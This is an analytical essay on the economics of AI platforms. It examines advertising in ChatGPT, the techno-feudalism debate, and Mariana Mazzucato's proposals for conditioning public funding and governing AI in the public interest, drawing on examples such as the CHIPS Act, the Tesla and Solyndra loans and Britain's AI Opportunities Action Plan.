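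Labels are weak protection, because Amazon labels its ads too and shoppers click them anyway. Placement is a better reason to think ChatGPT is different. An ad on Amazon takes the place of an organic result and pushes the others down, which is how the lamp seller lost her clicks. An ad in ChatGPT appears apart from the answer and doesn't change it. A lamp maker whom ChatGPT recommends for free keeps the recommendation when a rival buys an ad, although some of her customers may click on the rival.

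That difference could shrink. In February, OpenAI said that when several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant one first. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), most campaigns bid per click or for a result such as a sale, and the company planned to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that the system now runs auctions. None of this breaks the promise about answers, but a "native" format looks like the material around it, and the more an ad looks like advice, the more it resembles what the team found on Amazon.

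OpenAI also has strong reasons to sell more. Its goals were $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). An analyst quoted in August in MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) thought the 2026 target all but impossible. He was almost certainly right. The ad business only reached a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August, and $3 billion in December, so it will probably earn about half the target at most. At the December rate, each weekly user brings in about $2.50 a year. To reach $100 billion with twice as many users, OpenAI would need more than $40 from each.

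Outsiders will find it harder to catch a decline in ChatGPT than in Amazon search. Yu could record the same search six times a day and see which results were ads, but a chatbot writes a new answer every time and may adapt it to the user. Researchers could partly solve this by asking the same shopping questions from accounts on ad-free plans and accounts with ads, to see whether the answers favour advertisers, provided both accounts use the same model. OpenAI said in March that ads had had no effect on its measures of consumer trust, but gave no figures.

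### Losses, subscriptions and open models

Strauss's forecast was stronger than the one in the articles. In his 2024 slides he wrote that companies like OpenAI were not yet profitable and would "have to degrade quality" to become so. These companies still lose a great deal of money. That fits the history of the platforms, since Amazon also put growth before profit for years and turned to advertising later. But a company that earns less than it spends is not collecting rent overall. For now, investors are paying for part of what users get, and much of the money goes to the companies that supply chips and computing power.

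O'Reilly's *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* distinguishes rents that help a new market grow from rents that mainly benefit whoever has power over it. Ads that pay for a free service used by a billion people look like the first kind. Amazon's ads may have looked that way in 2016 too, so the rents a business collects in its early years are a poor guide to the kind it will collect later.

Subscriptions are a better reason to doubt Strauss's forecast. OpenAI also sells subscriptions, business services and access to its models for other companies' software. Those customers pay for good answers and can leave if the answers get worse, so the company can raise revenue without degrading its products. This protects only paying customers, and not all of them, since Go subscribers see ads. If quality falls, it will probably fall first on the cheap plans, where most customers have the least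 bargaining power.

Competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should also limit what a developer can charge. The best of them are only a few months behind the best closed models. A business that buys AI by the million words can switch between models fairly easily. Somebody who has told ChatGPT about her job and her children is less likely to switch, even if a rival is just as good. Strauss and colleagues' main point about Amazon was that alternatives do little for people who don't notice they need one.

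### Whether "feudalism" is the right word

The writer Evgeny Morozov rejected the comparison with feudalism in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason*, a 2022 essay in New Left Review that counted Mazzucato among the many thinkers who had adopted it. Feudal lords used force and legal privilege to take what their peasants produced and had little need to invest, whereas competition forces capitalists to invest. Morozov argued that Google is plainly capitalist, since it spends enormous sums on producing search results and makes its money by selling ads beside them. He also saw nothing feudal in technology companies taking things like people's data without paying, because capitalists have always used free or cheap resources where they could find them.

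Cédric Durand, a French economist whose book on "techno-feudalism" Morozov had criticised, replied in the same journal that heavy investment doesn't settle the matter, because a company can invest in order to capture what others produce. That is true, but it also describes many capitalists. Morozov seems to have the stronger argument about the term, and the sums now going into data centres make the picture of an idle landlord even less convincing. Mazzucato doesn't need the term, because the lamp seller loses the same $18 whatever the system is called, and the Amazon study doesn't rely on an analogy with the Middle Ages.

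Cecilia Rikap, an economist who has worked at Mazzucato's institute, offers a more serious alternative because she disagrees about where the power lies. Her book *The Rulers* (2026) is about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which she calls intellectual monopolies, meaning companies that capture knowledge and data and use them to control other businesses. In *Freeing Europe from Cloud Giants* (2026), an interview with Green European Journal, she distinguished two forms of control. A chokepoint is control over one market, such as Nvidia's over AI chips. A panopticon is a view across a whole network, which lets a company plan and direct what others do without owning them. She thinks only the three cloud companies combine several chokepoints with a panopticon of that size.

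Rikap compares the cloud to a supermarket for digital technology, because it offers ready-made software as well as rented computing power. Even a company as large as Netflix uses this software instead of writing every line itself. Customers can use it only while connected, and they never get the code. The cloud companies also learn from the researchers and start-ups around them. Rikap says they produce about 90% of their research jointly with other organisations, and Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* sets out her argument that investing in start-ups gives them influence well beyond the shares they own.

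Unlike attention rent, Rikap's account covers business software, which has no ads or rankings, and explains why DeepSeek changed so little. But control without ownership is hard to measure. Joint research is normal in science, and Rikap accepts that Meta and Nvidia do it too, so the 90% figure does not show who gains. OpenAI's growing independence from Microsoft is also hard to reconcile with her account, since Microsoft was its main investor and once its exclusive cloud supplier.

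Mazzucato has moved somewhat closer to Rikap's view. In 2025 she called the three cloud companies gatekeepers and asked what would happen if five private companies held most technical knowledge. But their accounts still differ. If Mazzucato's team is right, the thing to watch is what chatbots show users as advertising grows. Rikap's account implies that the cloud companies would take much of the profit from AI even if OpenAI kept every promise it has made about ads in ChatGPT.

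## The case for governing AI in the public interest

Mazzucato wants governments to decide who shares in the gains from AI before companies build businesses around keeping them. She calls this pre-distribution, as opposed to redistribution, in which the state taxes the gains afterwards. She argues for it mainly in her articles with Ramos, Gernone and Valletti.

Mazzucato applies her older ideas about public risk-taking and market shaping to AI. She argues that taxpayers should share in the proceeds because they paid for much of the early research, and that regulation alone is not enough because it tends to come after companies have decided how to design the technology.

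In Project Syndicate, Mazzucato and Gernone used the EU's AI Act to show what regulation can and can't do. EU regulators called the first draft "future-proof" in April 2021, then scrambled to update it after ChatGPT's release. Mazzucato and Gernone still thought the Act was worth having, and expected its ban on biometric policing to last no matter how the technology changed. The ban is narrower than they implied, since police may still use live facial recognition for some purposes, such as finding missing people.

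Governments could set terms for AI even if they had never paid for any of it, just as they do for cars and medicines regardless of who invented them. Past public funding matters to the argument mainly when the state asks for a share of the profits.

Public money did fund early AI research. In the extract from *The Common Good Economy* that Fortune published, Mazzucato describes a 1970s programme in which DARPA paid Carnegie Mellon, MIT and the Stanford Research Institute to work on speech recognition. It produced systems that could recognise about 1,000 words. She calls this near-human, which is generous, because even the best of them could only handle sentences that followed a restricted grammar. The programme is also less directly connected to ChatGPT than to voice assistants. Google researchers designed the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017,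 and private investors have paid for most of the computing power since.

### The internet, GPS and the telephone

Mazzucato and Gernone's best historical example is the internet. Its neutral design let Tim Berners-Lee launch the web without asking a network owner for permission. But Google and Amazon, which Mazzucato accuses of charging tolls, also grew up on this open network. Likewise, a government could pay for open AI models, and one or two companies could still control the apps people use.

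GPS began as a military system, and the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Bill Clinton's administration ended this practice in May 2000, making civilian receivers up to ten times as accurate. Mazzucato and Gernone say his administration set off a wave of innovation in navigation and logistics by opening GPS. The example is good evidence that a public decision can help create a large market, but not that the state has to get the terms right at the start, since the original terms were bad for civilians and the government changed them more than 20 years after launching the first satellite.

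The telephone example ended differently from how Mazzucato and Gernone described it. In 1955 AT&T persuaded the Federal Communications Commission to ban the Hush-A-Phone, a cup with no electrical parts that clipped on to the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear the caller. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in November 1956 in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, ruling that customers could use their telephones in ways that benefited them privately and did no public harm. The judges noted that a caller could get much the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece.

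In 1968 the commission built on that reasoning in its Carterfone decision, which let customers connect devices that did not harm the network. Answering machines and modems spread as a result, and modems later brought the internet into people's homes.

So the state did fix this market after the fact, and the fix was very valuable. Mazzucato and Gernone's worry about delay is still valid, because the maker of the Hush-A-Phone first complained in 1948, 20 years before the state adopted a general rule. AI companies replace their main products within months, so a remedy that slow would be nearly useless. But the telephone and GPS examples support open access more strongly than they support acting early.

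### What the articles propose

| Proposal | Authors and date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on public funding | Ramos and Mazzucato, December 2022; Mazzucato and Gernone, April 2024 | Hold companies to clear goals, openness, and labour and environmental standards |
| State capacity to build AI | Ramos and Mazzucato, December 2022 | Avoid relying on private companies for sensitive systems |
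| Profit sharing | Mazzucato and Gernone, April 2024 | Give the public a return on its investment |
| Compulsory algorithmic audits | Mazzucato and Valletti, February 2025 | Show how AI systems make money from users' attention |
| Digital windfall tax | Mazzucato and Valletti, February 2025 | Pay for open-source AI and public innovation |
| Public AI infrastructure | Mazzucato and Valletti, February 2025 | Follow the EU's EuroStack initiative, from chips to software |
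| Support for smaller firms | Mazzucato and Valletti, February 2025 | Make the state an "investor of first resort" |
| Reconsidering Google's purchase of DeepMind | Mazzucato and Valletti, February 2025 | Regain an independent British AI company |

The articles give no rates, budgets or timetables for any of these. Audits are probably the easiest to introduce, and an auditor with legal powers could check the effect of ChatGPT's ads far more thoroughly than outside researchers can.

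The windfall tax would be harder to make work. Mazzucato and Valletti call the internet a digital commons and justify the tax on the ground that AI platforms extract their data from it. But several of the biggest AI developers lose money, so a tax on their profits would raise little for now. A tax on revenue would avoid that problem. Britain's digital services tax has, since 2020, taken 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users, and it raises about £800 million a year. Amazon responded by raising its fees for British sellers by 2%. AI companies could likewise pass a new tax on to the small businesses that Mazzucato wants to protect.

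The DeepMind proposal comes from a remark by Ian Hogarth, a British investor, that the government might have done better to block the company's sale to Google. Google bought the London company in 2014 for a reported £400 million, which looks very cheap today. But an independent DeepMind would have needed an owner willing to fund losses for years. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. Reversing the takeover now would be nearly impossible, because Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023 and the combined group makes Gemini.

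Ramos and Mazzucato linked the state's lack of technical skill to outsourcing. A government that hires contractors for every difficult job never learns to do the work itself, so it can't judge whether the next contract is a good one. Mazzucato returned to state capacity in *Mariana Mazzucato Thinks We Need More Moonshots*, a May 2026 episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, including how to stop talented people leaving for the private sector. She also discussed the public money behind Silicon Valley's algorithms.

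Hogarth's later career suggests that governments can attract such people. From 2023 he chaired what is now Britain's AI Security Institute, which hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But the institute tests models that others build, and building them costs far more than testing them.

### How conditions on public money work

The CHIPS Act of 2022 is Mazzucato's main example of conditionality, the practice of attaching requirements to public support. It offered about $53 billion to companies making or researching semiconductors in the United States. They could not spend the money on dividends or on buying back their own shares. Companies receiving more than $150 million had to plan childcare for their workers and share profits above an agreed threshold with the government.

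The profit-sharing term was modest, as the Commerce Department capped the government's share at 75% of the grant. A chipmaker that received $1 billion would pay nothing back if its factory earned roughly what the company had forecast. If the factory earned far more, the company would share the excess until it had paid $750 million. Even then, taxpayers would be $250 million short, not counting any extra jobs and tax revenue.

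Mazzucato thought the conditions could have gone further. The minimum wage standards covered only labourers and mechanics, and she would have required companies to put workers on their boards. Supporters of the "abundance" agenda, who blame excessive rules for holding back building and investment, think such demands slow projects down. She replied that every contract has to be designed somehow, so the state may as well ask for something in return. But she accepted that too many conditions could stifle enterprise, and she didn't explain how to judge when that point has been reached.

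A new government can also drop the conditions its predecessor set. When the Trump administration took its stake in Intel in August 2025, it removed the profit-sharing terms on the company's earlier grants. Mazzucato had presented those terms as a model, though taxpayers may well do better from the shares.

Her other example is a pair of loans that the US Department of Energy backed in 2009, $465 million for Tesla and about $500 million for the solar company Solyndra. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later, and the public bore the loss. According to Mazzucato, the government would have received three million Tesla shares only if Tesla had failed. She thought it should have received them if Tesla succeeded, so that the gain could cover the loss on Solyndra.

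The idea is sensible, but Mazzucato's details are wrong. The government held warrants, or rights to buy about 3.1 million Tesla shares at $7.54 each, which it could have used from late 2018 if Tesla still owed it money. Tesla repaid the loan in May 2013, nine years early, which cancelled the warrants. She also put Tesla's share price at around $9 in 2009 and between $258 and $479 in 2013, but Tesla did not list on the stock market until 2010, and its shares stayed below $200 throughout 2013.

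Tesla's shares traded at around $90 when it repaid the loan. If the government had kept its warrants, they would have been worth about $250 million, roughly half of what it lost on Solyndra. That is much less than Mazzucato's prices imply, but still a large sum to give up. Tesla did pay interest, and by 2014 interest across the whole loan programme had slightly exceeded the programme's losses.

A condition only works if the company wants the money enough to accept it. Tesla was short of cash in 2009 and would probably have given up some shares. A leading AI developer can raise billions from private investors and would probably refuse a grant with a similar condition. Governments have more bargaining power over things that investors can't supply, such as grid connections, planning permission and access to health records.

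### Britain's AI plan

Keir Starmer's government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. The plan aimed to increase publicly controlled AI computing power twentyfold by 2030 and to save money in public services by automating tasks. The government also announced £14 billion of commitments from technology companies.

In the article that Arab News reprinted, Mazzucato and Valletti complained that the plan put billions into AI without clear objectives. They feared that public money would end up with foreign hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, and that Britain would lose control of public-sector data. They cited the National Health Service's seven-year contract with the American software company Palantir, worth up to £330 million, as an example of what to avoid. They also warned that AI could not replace real investment in public services.

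The £14 billion was private money, however, not government spending, and about £12 billion of it came from Vantage, an American data centre developer. The government also promised twentyfold growth in public computing power, which was very close to the public infrastructure that Mazzucato and Valletti wanted. Their complaint about conditions is stronger, because a foreign data centre uses scarce British electricity and land, and the government could have asked for something in exchange.

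Mazzucato and Valletti also doubted that AI would deliver the growth the government hoped for, and cited economists' widely differing estimates. Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by at most 0.07% a year over the next decade, while Philippe Aghion put the figure at 1.3%. Mazzucato and Valletti also cited Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues for a possible one-off gain of 14% within months.

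Acemoglu estimated that within ten years companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's work, and that it would cut the cost of that work by about 15%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Aghion and his co-author Simon Bunel instead compared AI with electricity and information technology, which gave a range of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. Mazzucato and Valletti quoted the top of that range. When Aghion and Bunel put other studies' numbers into Acemoglu's method, their middle estimate was about 0.7 points a year, ten times his.

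The 14% figure does not belong in this comparison. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues studied about 5,000 customer-support workers at one software company who received an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, the workers resolved 14% more problems an hour. The least experienced improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly improved. If customer support makes up 2% of an economy's output, a 14% gain in customer support produces a one-time increase of just under 0.3% in total output.

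All of these estimates also rely on evidence from before the current generation of AI, which can do much more, so Acemoglu's upper limit is probably too low. But Mazzucato and Valletti's warning doesn't depend on a precise forecast. If the growth doesn't happen, Britain could have a larger deficit and important infrastructure under foreign control.

Mazzucato and Valletti had asked the government to put homegrown firms first, and the results so far give them some support. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling (2026) used freedom of information disclosures to show that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund are American-owned. That share doesn't show where most of the money went, and an American-owned firm may still employ British researchers. But unless the fund keeps a stake or has a right to repayment when a company moves abroad, it could finance another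 company like DeepMind and lose it in the same way.

Public computing power has grown too, although little of the growth is due to the plan so far. Britain's most powerful AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips, but the previous government had announced it in 2023. Although the computer is publicly owned, its dependence on American chips leaves it far short of the independence that EuroStack's supporters want.

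### Whether governments can drive the bargain

In September 2026 the economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean interviewed Mazzucato for Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't*. Zingales called the common good "the oldest con in Washington", since every lobbyist claims his client serves it. He objected that Mazzucato wants to put governments in charge of redesigning markets when the companies in those markets keep capturing governments. McLean asked whether the book was a real programme or a set of words that capitalism would adopt without changing anything.

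*The Common Good Economy* is partly an attempt to answer this. It sets out five principles: a clear purpose, public participation, shared knowledge, shared rewards, and transparency with accountability. In her launch essay, Mazzucato wrote that neglecting any of them leaves a policy open to capture. In a September interview with the German magazine Surplus, Mazzucato (2026) again defended her ideas by saying that governments misapply them.

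Transparency is the most useful part of this answer, because publishing a contract is easy and lets journalists and rival companies find the bad terms. An obvious first step is for the government to publish who owns the companies in Britain's AI fund, which was established only through freedom of information disclosures. But a captured government has little reason to publish anything. The Hush-A-Phone case, in which a court overruled the commission that had sided with AT&T, suggests another defence: an independent body that can overrule the captured one.

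A review of the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2026) made the objection from the left. The reviewer liked Mazzucato's tools but thought she said too little about why governments so rarely use them, given lobbying and the revolving door between government and finance. "Participation" could mean workers owning a company or a consultation that everybody ignores. The reviewer also found little in the book about parties, elections and unions. Mazzucato's launch essay does mention that organised labour had to fight for some of the conditions in American industrial policy. That point is probably a better answer to Zingales than the five principles.

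The reviewer also asked whether some things, such as health care and housing, should be taken largely out of the market. The same question arises for AI. Mazzucato and Valletti wrote that AI "should be a public good, not a corporate tollbooth", but most of their proposals would leave companies in control of it and improve the terms for using it.

Other economists doubt that the state was ever the entrepreneur Mazzucato describes. Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi argued in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that officials seldom foresee what people will want. They say the agencies she praises were mostly pursuing military goals, and businesses found the uses that made the research valuable to everyone else. GPS fits this account well. Mazzucato replies that venture capitalists also back plenty of failures, and that nobody concludes from Solyndra that venture capitalists should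 stop investing.

Good evidence supports Mazzucato's view that public research encourages private research. Enrico Moretti and colleagues found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that when governments in rich countries spent 10% more on research, companies increased their own research spending by 5 to 6%. This finding supports funding science generously, but it is much less informative about whether officials can choose the right direction for AI.

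Even a capable and honest British government would have far less money than the hyperscalers. In the same month as Starmer's plan, Microsoft said it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in one financial year. The £14 billion ($17.4 billion at the time) that Britain celebrated was little more than a fifth of that, and companies were to spend it over several years.

Mazzucato and her co-authors did not suggest matching such sums. Mazzucato and Gernone accepted that the best strategy for the United States might not suit Britain, and Mazzucato and Valletti wanted to connect and organise existing computing resources without necessarily replacing everything Big Tech owns. A country can run a downloaded open model in its hospitals for a tiny fraction of the cost of developing one, but it would still depend on someone else to make the next model.

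Barcelona's approach, one of the examples in Mazzucato's launch essay, is closer to what a government with a modest budget can afford. From 2016 the city invested €75 million a year in a digital plan that treated municipal data as a shared resource, and it tested tools that let residents decide who could use their information. Britain has much more to bargain with, including the health records of almost its entire population, which a developer with $80 billion to spend on data centres could not reproduce.
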